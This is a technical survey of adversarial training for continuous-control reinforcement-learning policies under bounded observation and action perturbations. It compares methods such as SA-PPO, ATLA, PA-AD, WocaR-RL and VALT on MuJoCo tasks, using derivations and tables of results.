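# Adversarial training of continuous-control policies against worst-case observations and actions

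## What it means to perturb observations and actions at once

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward at each time step and adjusts itself to collect more. A controller that runs a robot or a vehicle relies on sensors to observe its surroundings and on actuators to carry out its commands. Either can fail because of noise or tampering. Adversarial training is one way to prepare the controller for such failures. During training, a second procedure, the adversary, corrupts the sensor readings or the commands as harmfully as it can within a fixed limit on the size of the change, and the controller has to learn its task anyway.

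Researchers have mostly studied errors in observations or actions separately. Erdem and Üre (2025) criticize the field in general for this in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, and *SAJA* (2025), a paper on attacks against multi-agent systems, makes the same criticism. A real machine can suffer both kinds of error at once, and a small calculation below shows how training against one kind can leave a controller worse at handling the other.

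### Policies, returns and the usual test tasks

A *policy* π maps an observation to an action, or to a probability distribution from which the program samples one. Its *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). *Clean return* is the return the policy earns without interference. In *continuous control*, actions are vectors of real numbers, such as the torques at a robot's joints, rather than choices from a short list. The harm from an attack varies in degree and accumulates over hundreds of steps, whereas an attacker of an image classifier can aim for a single wrong answer.

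Most of the experiments run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the policy controls one of a few jointed bodies and is rewarded mainly for moving it forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid is a rough human figure. The policy observes the positions and velocities of the body's parts, which amount to 17 numbers for Walker2d, 111 for Ant and 376 for Humanoid.

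*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) improves a policy in small steps by clipping any update that would shift its action probabilities too far. *Actor-critic* methods train two networks together, an actor that outputs the action and a critic that estimates how much return will follow. PPO normally has a critic, and so does DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), but the two critics differ in a way that matters to an attacker. DDPG's critic scores an action in a given state, while PPO's scores only the state.

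### Three things that go by the name "state perturbation"

In the robust control literature, this phrase can mean a false observation, a physical displacement of the true state, or a change in the dynamics. A policy that withstands one of these may not withstand the other two.

A false observation does not change the true state of the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS reading and hits a wall. A physical displacement, such as a shove that moves a walker sideways, does change the state, and the sensors may well report the new position correctly. Changed dynamics alter how one state leads to the next. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention a road with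 a different surface and a robot whose mass somebody has redistributed, so that it topples when it runs its old policy. Some authors use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean only robustness to changed dynamics. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, warn readers about this confusion.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), classifies attacks more finely, by which of five elements of a single time step the adversary alters. The examples below follow the survey's and use a self-driving car that is about to change lanes.

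| Element the adversary touches | Moment | What happens to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Before the decision | The sensors misplace the traffic; the traffic has not moved |
| Action | Between decision and execution | The policy picks a steering angle and the wheels turn to a slightly different one |
| Current state | After the decision, before its effect | Nearby vehicles shift once the car has committed itself |
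| Transition | During the step | Surrounding vehicles drive at unusual speeds |
| Next state | After the step, before the next decision | The car finds the traffic rearranged, and can see that it is |

In this scheme, only the top row counts as an alteration of what the agent perceives. Schott and colleagues group the other four, including the altered action, as alterations of the dynamics, because a changed action is indistinguishable to the policy from a changed response by the environment. They also note that a false observation has no effect unless it changes the decision at that step, whereas an altered action directly affects the next state and, through it, every later state.

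Many experiments stay with the top two rows because observations and actions are easier to corrupt in simulation. An experimenter can edit a vector as it passes from one function to another, which works in any simulator, whereas displacing the state or changing the dynamics requires access to the simulator's internals. Attacks on observations and actions are also at least conceivable outside the laboratory. Xiao and colleagues list malware in the software that processes camera images, interception of wireless traffic between robot and computer, and a flaw in the Bluetooth link that carries commands to an actuator.

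In this report, an *observation perturbation* is a bounded change to the policy's input that leaves the true state unchanged. An *action perturbation* is a bounded change to the policy's output before it is executed. A *joint adversary* makes both kinds of change in the same episode.

### The joint problem

One time step under a joint adversary runs in this order:

1. The environment is in its true state s_t.
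2. The adversary chooses δ_t, and the policy receives the false observation s_t + δ_t.
3. The policy chooses an action a_t on the strength of that observation.
4. The adversary chooses η_t, and the actuator executes a_t + η_t.
5. The environment moves from the *true* state s_t, under the altered action, to s_{t+1}, and the policy collects its reward r_t.

The aim of training is the policy that does best when the adversary does its worst:

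max over π, min over δ and η, of E[ Σ γᵗ r_t ],

subject to ‖δ_t‖∞ ≤ ε_s and ‖η_t‖∞ ≤ ε_a at every step t.

The two limits, ε_s and ε_a, are called *budgets*. The ∞-norm picks out the largest entry of a vector, so a budget of ε_s lets the adversary shift every observed number by up to ε_s at the same time. The allowed observations form a box around the true state, which *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes as the choice of most related work on observations. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the same kind of box around the action. Zhang and colleagues allowed 0.05 on Walker2d and 0.075 on Hopper and Humanoid, after normalizing the observations. Without such rescaling, a shift too small to notice in a velocity could be huge for an angle. ε_s and ε_a can't be compared directly, because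 one is in units of observation and the other in units of action. Some methods also cap how much a perturbation may change from one step to the next, a restriction called temporal coupling. The formula above has no such cap, so δ may jump from one end of its range to the other.

The problem also depends on how much the adversary sees before it chooses its perturbations. Schott and colleagues take the general case to be an adversary that knows the state, the observation and the chosen action. Erdem and Üre train an adversary that receives only the true state and chooses both perturbations from it. Waiting to see the action can't hurt an adversary, and it can help against a policy that picks its actions at random. Against a deterministic policy it gains the adversary nothing in principle, because the action already follows from the observation.

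A joint adversary can set its perturbation to zero in either channel, so it can reproduce any observation-only or action-only attack within the same budgets. The worst case over both channels is therefore never better for the policy than the worst case over one. It is less obvious how the *best policy* changes when the adversary can perturb both channels instead of one.

### An illustration in one dimension

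Here is an invented system, small enough to solve by hand. A single number x measures how far something has strayed from its target. Each step it evolves as

x' = 0.9x + u + η, with u = −k(x + δ).

Without control, the state x shrinks by a tenth per step. The controller receives the sensor reading x + δ, where |δ| ≤ ε_s, and outputs the action −k(x + δ). The actuator then adds an error η to that action, where |η| ≤ ε_a. The aim is to keep the largest long-run |x| small.

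Substituting the second formula into the first gives x' = (0.9 − k)x − kδ + η. The worst the adversary can do is to hold both errors at their limits and in the same direction (δ = −ε_s and η = +ε_a, say), which shoves x by kε_s + ε_a at every step. For k between 0 and 0.9, x settles where the shove balances the shrinkage, at

(kε_s + ε_a) / (0.1 + k).

| Attack | k = 0 | k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only, ε_s = 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
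| Action only, ε_a = 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Both, ε_s = 1 and ε_a = 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Both, ε_s = 1 and ε_a = 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Training only against false readings leads to k = 0, a controller that ignores its sensor, so it cannot be fooled but also cannot correct anything. Training only against actuator errors leads to k = 0.9, which cancels each deviation in one step as long as the reading is true. Each gains robustness on one channel by giving it up on the other. Under both attacks, the best k depends on the budgets. It is 0.9 when ε_a is 0.2 and 0 when ε_a is 0.05. The switch comes at ε_a = 0.1, where every k in the range gives exactly 1.0. No intermediate k ever beats both of the single-channel solutions.

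The conflict comes from the term −kδ. It enters the equation in the same place as η, so a sensor error of ε_s has the same effect as an actuator error of kε_s. A policy that reacts strongly to its observations amplifies errors in them, while one that reacts weakly lets real disturbances persist. A neural network that takes a 376-number observation can't be reduced to a single gain k. It can react strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and it may have memory that lets it average out bad readings. The example therefore proves that the conflict can happen, but not how often it does.

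Erdem and Üre trained agents on simulated control tasks in MuJoCo Playground and report that training against observation attacks did not make the agents robust to action attacks, or vice versa. They claim to be the first to show this experimentally. Their formal model has one setting for the strength of observation perturbations and another for action perturbations. It reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning when both are zero, and to a problem with only one kind of perturbation when just one is zero.

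They also found a difficulty that the formula doesn't show. An adversary that learns to attack both channels in the straightforward way often fails to balance them, which leaves the policy it trains less robust than it could be. In their remedy, ASA-PPO, the adversary learns how to split its effort between observations and actions. They report that the resulting policies clearly outperformed standard PPO and the single-channel methods under observation attacks, action attacks and both together. However, no policy can beat an exact solution to the action-only problem on that problem. If a jointly trained policy really does better under worst-case action attacks than a policy trained only against them, then the latter's training stopped short of the optimum. This is quite possible with neural networks, but it doesn't remove the underlying conflict.

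### Adversarial training as a way of solving the game

The max-min problem is a zero-sum game, in which the adversary loses one unit of reward for every unit the policy gains. Nobody has a way to solve it exactly for bodies the size of Humanoid, so researchers use adversarial training to approximate a solution.

If the policy is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. Training the adversary is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the sign of the reward flipped, and any standard algorithm can be used. Zhang and colleagues did this for false observations in their 2021 paper, within a formal model known as the state-adversarial decision process. The argument doesn't depend on whether the adversary alters observations or actions, so it also applies to altered actions, for which the literature has two formal models of its own, and to both at once. An adversary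 trained this way is a *learned adversary*.

When a policy trains against a fixed adversary that alters only actions, it still faces an ordinary problem with slightly unusual dynamics. If the adversary falsifies observations, the policy no longer knows the true state, and the problem becomes partially observable. Zhang and colleagues point out that a record of past observations and actions can help in this case. The joint problem is also partially observable, which makes it harder than the problem with altered actions alone.

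*Alternating training* updates the policy for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary against the frozen policy, and repeats. Schott and colleagues report that training becomes unstable if the adversary changes too fast, but that a policy trained too long against one frozen adversary overfits to it, forgets how to deal with earlier ones and starts to oscillate. They say that in practice the adversary usually gets more updates per round than the policy. In the extreme case, where the adversary never changes, the policy adapts to that adversary's particular perturbations. It may also reach states that the adversary never encountered in its own training, where those perturbations are no longer especially harmful.

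The main alternative to a learned adversary is to compute each perturbation afresh from the networks' gradients. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) starts with a perturbation at or near zero. It computes the direction in which a small change would do the most harm, takes a small step in that direction, clips the result to stay within the budget, and repeats for a set number of steps. Harm is measured by a quantity such as the critic's estimate of future return or the distance between the policy's actions with and without the perturbation. PGD needs no second policy, but in control tasks it usually treats each time step in isolation, and its measure of harm is only a proxy for the effect on the return. A learned adversary can do less damage now in order to steer the body into a position where it will fall over later.

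The two approaches also differ in what the attacker must know. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the policy's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradients that PGD requires, while in a *black-box* attack it lacks this knowledge. Xiao and colleagues further divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker can query the policy with inputs of its choosing. A learned adversary can be trained without the policy's gradients, as in Erdem and Üre's experiments, but it must run the policy many times and observe the reward. For observation perturbations, the experiments suggest that black-box attacks are stronger than white-box ones, even though the attacker knows less.

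### Why a surviving policy may not be a robust one

*Return under attack* is the return a policy earns against a stated adversary. The worst case is the lowest return that any adversary within the budget could inflict. The two are equal only if the stated adversary is optimal. Otherwise, the return under attack is higher than the worst case. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 measurements on PPO policies with no robust training show how large this gap can be. They perturbed only the observations, and only at test time, and averaged over 50 episodes.

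| Task | Clean return | Random noise | Gradient of the training critic | Largest change in action | Strongest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 884 |

An evaluator who ran only three of the attacks in the Walker2d row would have reported that the policy keeps about 97 percent of its return or more. Another attack with the same budget, which trains its own value function to find harmful directions, leaves the policy with a fifth of its return. On Humanoid, the policy seems to do better under random noise and the critic attack, but this may mean very little because the standard deviation in the clean runs is above 1,000.

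Returns can fall even lower than those in the right-hand column. A year later, Zhang and colleagues trained adversaries against policies for Ant and HalfCheetah. The strongest earlier attack had made these agents stall, with less than a tenth of their clean return. The trained adversary made them run backwards and collect a large negative return. It also lowered the returns of robustly trained agents that had held up fairly well against the older attacks.

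A weak attack can make policies look more robust than they are and, worse, rank two of them in the wrong order. In the earlier one-dimensional system with ε_s = 1 and ε_a = 0.2, suppose independent random errors, spread evenly over the same ranges, replace the adversary. The typical size of x (its root mean square) is then about 0.26 for k = 0 and 0.53 for k = 0.9, so k = 0 looks better under random noise. But the worst-case sizes are 2.0 for k = 0 and 1.1 for k = 0.9, so k = 0.9 is better against the adversary.

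The same system shows why a new adversary has to be trained for each policy under test. Suppose an adversary is trained against k = 0. That controller ignores its sensor, so δ has no effect and the adversary may well leave it at zero. Against k = 0.9, this adversary lets x settle at 0.2, which makes the controller look excellent. An adversary trained against k = 0.9 would learn to use δ and drive x to 1.1. A similar problem can arise whenever an evaluator reuses the adversary from training, because the policy adapted to that adversary throughout training. Erdem and Üre cite a finding by Gleave and colleagues that, in games between learning agents, policies trained alongside an adversary did not stay robust when a different adversary replaced it at test time.

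The working rule for evaluation is to freeze the finished policy, train new attackers against it from scratch, preferably several of different kinds, and report the lowest return that any of them achieves. For a joint threat, the set should also include observation-only and action-only attackers. A joint attacker can do anything they can, so if one of them does more damage within the same budgets, the joint search stopped too early and its result is a poor estimate of the worst case.

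## Training against worst-case observations

Most work on false observations uses the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards R(s, a, s′), probabilities p(s′|s, a) of moving from one state to another, and the discount factor γ. An SA-MDP adds a set B(s) of the observations that the adversary may show the policy when the true state is s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one observation from this set. The policy draws its action from π(a|ν(s)), while the environment transitions from the true state s. In the experiments, B(s) is the box that extends ε_s to either side of the true state, and the adversary does not change the actions.

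### Why the agent's problem is harder than the adversary's

For a fixed policy without memory, the worst-case value of a state satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to the worst-case value.

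The equation also describes the adversary's decision process, in which the fixed policy is part of the dynamics. The adversary's action is the observation ŝ, and the transition probabilities are Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a). Under mild conditions, the adversary has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

The agent has no such guarantee. In a three-state example, an adversary that swaps the observations makes the normally optimal policy choose wrongly in every state and earn nothing, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a memoryless policy that is best from every state may not exist, because doing better from one state can mean doing worse from another.

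Memory can help because the agent faces a partially observable problem. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues showed this on a small grid with a target and several traps, where the adversary could report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The policy that was optimal without an adversary repeatedly walked into a trap. A controller with eight memory states earned close to the full reward against the same adversary, though they didn't train a new adversary against the controller. The grid policy was a table, so its weakness can't have come from an oversensitive neural network. A trained policy can have both an oversensitive network and the weakness seen in the grid policy, and methods differ in which one they address.

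### Penalizing sensitivity

The 2020 paper treats the network's sensitivity. It bounds the value that any state can lose under the best adversary by

α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · max|R|.

D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the policy does nearly the same thing for every observation in the box, the adversary can't reduce its reward much.

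Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant to 2 max|R|/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 this raises it by only 1 percent, from about 19,800 to 20,000 times the largest reward. They also replaced the maximum over states with an average over the states that the policy visits, which is closer to what the programs compute. Either way, the bound is very loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no two returns can differ by more than 200, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01, and it serves mainly to motivate a penalty.

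For PPO the policy is a mean action μ(s) plus Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and the penalty for each visited state is

½ · max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

This measures how far a false observation can move the mean action. The gradient is zero at the true state, so ordinary gradient ascent can't start there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the gradient steps or use *convex relaxation*, which passes the whole box of allowed observations through the network layer by layer and gives an upper bound on the shift. Training never runs an episode with false observations. The resulting method, SA-PPO, raised the lowest return under five attacks from 914 to 2,468 on Walker2d and from 884 to 6,074 on Humanoid, with no loss of clean return on either.

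Simply training PPO on perturbed observations failed in the same experiments. When half the steps used perturbations computed from the gradients of PPO's own critic, the clean return on Walker2d fell to −11. One likely reason is that this critic scores only states, so the search finds an observation that looks like a bad state but may not provoke a bad action.

### ATLA: a learned adversary in the training loop

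The 2021 paper addresses weaknesses in the policy itself. Its method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), trains both the agent and the adversary with PPO. At each step, the adversary's network takes the true state s and outputs a shift Δ, and the program clips s + Δ to the box before passing it to the agent.

The agent and the adversary each get one update per round, on a fresh batch of episodes. The agent's critic also learns from the false observations, because giving it the true states made the results worse. For memory, Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that carries forward a summary of earlier inputs. They trained 21 agents for each set-up and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell below gives that agent's clean return, then its lowest return under six kinds of attack.

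| Training | Walker2d (ε_s = 0.05) | Ant (ε_s = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Penalty only (SA-PPO) | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory helps little unless the policy is trained against an adversary. On Walker2d, ATLA with memory outperforms the penalty, and combining them adds almost nothing. On Ant, ATLA is weak unless the penalty is added. An adversary for Ant has to learn to output 111 numbers at every step, and one that learns this badly does not train the policy well.

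### PA-AD: choosing the action first

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made the adversary's learning task smaller. Showing the agent ν(s) instead of s in effect replaces the policy π(·|s) with π(·|ν(s)), so the adversary can choose a target action and leave the search for a suitable observation to a separate routine. Their attack, PA-AD, has two parts. The *director* is a learned policy that takes the true state and outputs a target action, which on Ant has 8 dimensions, compared with 111 for an observation. The *actor* (unrelated to the actor in actor-critic methods) then searches the box for the observation ŝ that brings π(ŝ) closest to the target. The agent acts on ŝ, and the director is trained on the negative of the agent's reward.

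When the policy is random over a finite list of actions, the director chooses a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the box allows. Sun and colleagues proved that making the largest possible shift does not weaken the attack, because at least one optimal attack lies on the outer edge of the set of policies the adversary can induce. They also proved that an optimal director yields an optimal adversary. The proofs assume finitely many states and an actor that solves its search exactly, conditions that the MuJoCo experiments can only approximate. Against ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, the older learned adversary was stronger, reducing the return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD. PA-AD also needs white-box access to the policy, which is no obstacle during training.

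Sun and colleagues then attacked the best ATLA agents (with memory and penalty) and trained new agents by alternating with PA-AD.

| Task | ε_s | ATLA, clean | ATLA, lowest in 2021 paper | ATLA, lowest with PA-AD added | PA-AD training, clean | PA-AD training, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 3,449 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,842 | 3,239 | 1,224 | 4,178 | 2,248 |
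| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 6,157 | 4,806 | 2,576 | 6,289 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 | 5,469 | 2,986 |

A better attacker with the same budget eliminated almost all of the Ant agent's apparent robustness. On Hopper, the agent trained with PA-AD scored 2,521 against PA-AD but only 1,529 against the older learned adversary, so it had adapted partly to the kind of attack it trained with.

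### What this means for a joint attack

An action adversary can move every entry of the action by up to ε_a whatever the policy, while an observation adversary can only produce actions that the policy would take somewhere in the box. If no false observation within the budget moves any entry of the action by more than Lε_s, then a joint adversary can move each entry of the executed action by at most Lε_s + ε_a from its value under the true observation. In the one-dimensional example, L was the gain k.

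The sensitivity penalty reduces L but does not change ε_a. Early in training, when the network may react sharply to small changes in its input, perturbed observations can pose most of the danger. Once the network is smoother, the adversary may do more damage by perturbing actions. Its best balance between the two therefore changes as the policy learns.

The set of reachable actions also has a different shape. The action adversary can change each of Ant's eight torques separately, whereas a false observation changes them together, in combinations determined by the policy network. If the policy has memory, a false observation can also alter later actions, so a bound on the current action doesn't account for all the harm. Sun and colleagues noted that both attacks effectively change the policy and left training against both to future work, which GRAD later addressed.

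### WocaR-RL: worst-case values without an attacker

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, used the set of reachable actions directly. Call it A_adv(s). Their method, WocaR-RL, trains an extra critic to satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′)].

The critic learns to estimate the worst-case value of taking action a in state s from transitions the agent has already collected, so no attacker has to interact with the environment. To approximate A_adv, the set of actions the attacker can induce, the program uses convex relaxation to compute lower and upper limits for each entry of the action. It then uses 50 gradient steps to search the resulting box for the action with the lowest value under the critic. The box contains every reachable action but usually some unreachable ones too, which can make the estimate too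 low. A search that misses the minimum or an inaccurate critic can make it too high, so the estimate isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

The policy's loss has two additional terms. The first rewards actions with a high worst-case value. The second penalizes sensitivity, weighting each state by the gap between its best and worst action values, so that training smooths the network most where a wrong action would do the most harm. On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues report 20 percent more return under the strongest attack than with PA-AD training. Their walker crouches, while the one trained with PA-AD hops on one leg. They suggest that the hopping may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker.

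### Virtual alternative training

PPO discards its data after each update. *Off-policy* methods such as soft actor-critic (SAC) reuse old experience and need much less of it, but they fit badly with ATLA, whose adversary has to learn from the behaviour of a frozen agent. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) avoids this with virtual alternative training, or VALT. Because the game is zero-sum, the agent's critic can serve both sides. Leaving aside SAC's bonus for randomness, the agent's value when it sees ŝ in state s is V(s, ŝ), the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that π(·|ŝ) would choose. VALT's adversary then follows a formula,

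ν(ŝ|s) ∝ exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α_attk) for ŝ in the box.

As α_attk decreases, the attack distribution shifts from nearly uniform noise to nearly the worst case. VALT-SOFT trains a network to imitate this distribution. VALT-EPS gives the policy either the worst observation PGD can find, with a fixed probability, or a random one. Training therefore falls between random and worst-case perturbations, while the tests also include worst-case attacks.

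The same paper retrained the earlier methods and attacked all the methods in the same way, with the budgets listed above. Each cell gives the clean return and the lowest return under attack for the median training run.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalty | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| ATLA | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
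| PA-AD training | 5,137 / 3,235 | 2,522 / 1,020 | 3,370 / 1,625 | 5,350 / 2,700 |
| WocaR-RL | 4,388 / 1,566 | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 5,501 / −637 |
| SAC | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
| SAC with penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

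VALT-EPS is clearly ahead on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, undefended SAC does almost as well, and on Walker2d and Ant, an agent trained with only the penalty has the highest worst score. WocaR-RL is the best of the PPO methods on Walker2d and the worst on Ant. These rankings are uncertain because each figure averages only 20 episodes and some vary widely (the 3,442 has a standard deviation of 2,428). On HalfCheetah and Ant, the most damaging attack on VALT-EPS followed the gradient of the agent's own critic. An attacker who can get hold of a critic trained to anticipate the worst case can use it to find that case.

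### Robustness as a constraint

Andam and colleagues returned to the penalties in 2026 and derived bounds of one form for three of them:

clean return − worst-case return ≤ (a term specific to the method) + constant × (average D_TV between the clean and the attacked policy).

For SA-PPO the specific term is zero. For WocaR-RL it is the negative of the worst-case critic's estimate of how favourable the policy's actions are. The third method, Radial (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2021), computes PPO's loss as if the adversary had made good actions as unlikely and bad ones as likely as the box permits. Its specific term measures how bad the attacked policy's actions are, as estimated by the ordinary critic. The sensitivity penalty appears in all three bounds, and Andam and colleagues give this as the reason that adding it to the other methods helps. That is plausible, but lowering an upper bound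 on a gap doesn't necessarily lower the gap.

They then made the penalty weight, λ, a learned parameter. Training maximizes the clean return subject to a limit on the worst case, and λ rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while it satisfies it. The earlier methods correspond to a fixed λ. RaC-Mono requires that the worst case never get worse from one update to the next. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial limit the drop in return under attack to a fraction η of the clean return, and estimate the drop with the SA-PPO and Radial bounds.

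For each method and task, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against the finished policy. The table cells again show the clean return and the lowest return under attack, with the usual budgets. The tasks did not include Ant.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
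| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Radial with SA penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL without penalty | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with SA penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

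A constrained method has the highest worst score on each task, but no single method is best on all of them. RaC-Radial does worse than plain Radial on HalfCheetah, and RaC-Mono falls far behind WocaR-RL with the penalty on Walker2d. The penalty itself has the clearest effect. WocaR-RL nearly collapses without it, although Liang and colleagues had found that their method still beat ATLA on Hopper when neither used the penalty. They had also explained why a method might do badly without it. If the network is very sensitive, almost any action is reachable, so the worst-case value comes out low.

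These scores somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because Andam and colleagues tried many settings and reported the agent that did best under attack, whereas the ATLA paper reported a median. The tolerance η also poorly predicts how much return an agent will lose under attack. At γ = 0.99 and η = 20 percent, the loose constant allows an average distance of at most 0.001 before the program counts the constraint as violated. The program also drops some terms of the bound and estimates the largest reward from recent episodes. The RaC-SA agent for HalfCheetah trained with a tolerance of 50 percent and lost 4 percent of its return under the strongest attack, while the one for Hopper trained with a tolerance of 20 percent and lost 53 percent.

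## Training against worst-case actions

When an adversary disturbs only the actions, the policy still sees the true state after every disturbance and can correct for it at the next step. The agent and the adversary play an ordinary two-player game, whose theory is old and fairly complete. The hard parts are deciding what the adversary may do and finding its best move with little computation.

### Two models of a disturbed action

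Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, gave the agent π and the adversary π̄ the same range of actions and combined their choices in two ways. In the *probabilistic* model, the adversary takes over completely with probability α:

π_mix(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π̄(a|s).

In the *noisy* model, both players act at every step and the actuator executes a weighted average:

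a = (1 − α) b + α b̄, with b drawn from π(·|s) and b̄ from π̄(·|s).

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the agent chooses 0.6, the adversary chooses −1, and α is 0.1. In the probabilistic model, the motor executes 0.6 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. In the noisy model, it always executes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.44. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic model to a sudden push and the noisy model to a constant force or a robot that is heavier than expected.

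For this motor, the noisy model is equivalent to multiplying the agent's command by 1 − α and then adding a perturbation with budget ε_a = α. The probabilistic model has no such budget, because it limits how often the adversary interferes but not how far the adversary moves the action.

The two models also differ in whether the agent can benefit from acting randomly. In the probabilistic model, a deterministic policy can always do as well as a random one. The value of a state splits into a part that depends only on the agent's choice and a part that depends only on the adversary's, so neither player gains by randomizing. In the noisy model, a random policy can do better. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a task that has one state and a reward of a² for actions between −1 and 1. With α = 0.1, if the agent always plays 1, the adversary always plays −1, so the executed action is 0.8 and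 the reward is 0.64. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between −1 and 1, the adversary's best choice is 0, and the agent earns 0.9² = 0.81. This advantage disappears if the adversary sees the result of the toss before it chooses.

### Training with a second player

Tessler and colleagues proved that, for finite problems, a form of alternating training solves the probabilistic model. In each round, the agent finds its best policy against the current adversary, and the adversary then moves a fraction η of the way towards the choices that look worst one step ahead. Each round multiplies the distance to the solution by at most 1 − η + γη, where γ is the discount factor. This guarantee is weak in practice, since at γ = 0.99 even a full step (η = 1) is guaranteed to reduce the distance by only 1 percent. In the noisy model, the adversary's update would require solving a small max-min problem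 in every state, but Tessler and colleagues use the simpler update there too, as a heuristic.

AR-DDPG adds an adversary network to DDPG. It executes a combination of the agent's and adversary's actions, plus some exploration noise, and trains one critic to estimate the return of the combined action. Gradient updates then train the agent to raise the critic's estimate and the adversary to lower it. Both networks are deterministic, so the agent cannot learn the randomized policy that the noisy model may require.

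They tuned the settings on Hopper, with α between 0.01 and 0.2, and tested each policy on body masses not used in training. The probabilistic model worked best at α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy model was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could change its results radically. They then moved to other MuJoCo tasks with α = 0.1. On most of them, both models gave higher returns than plain DDPG, with or without random actions replacing some of the policy's own. On InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole, the probabilistic model did worse than DDPG, possibly because an adversary of that strength prevents the agent from learning the task.

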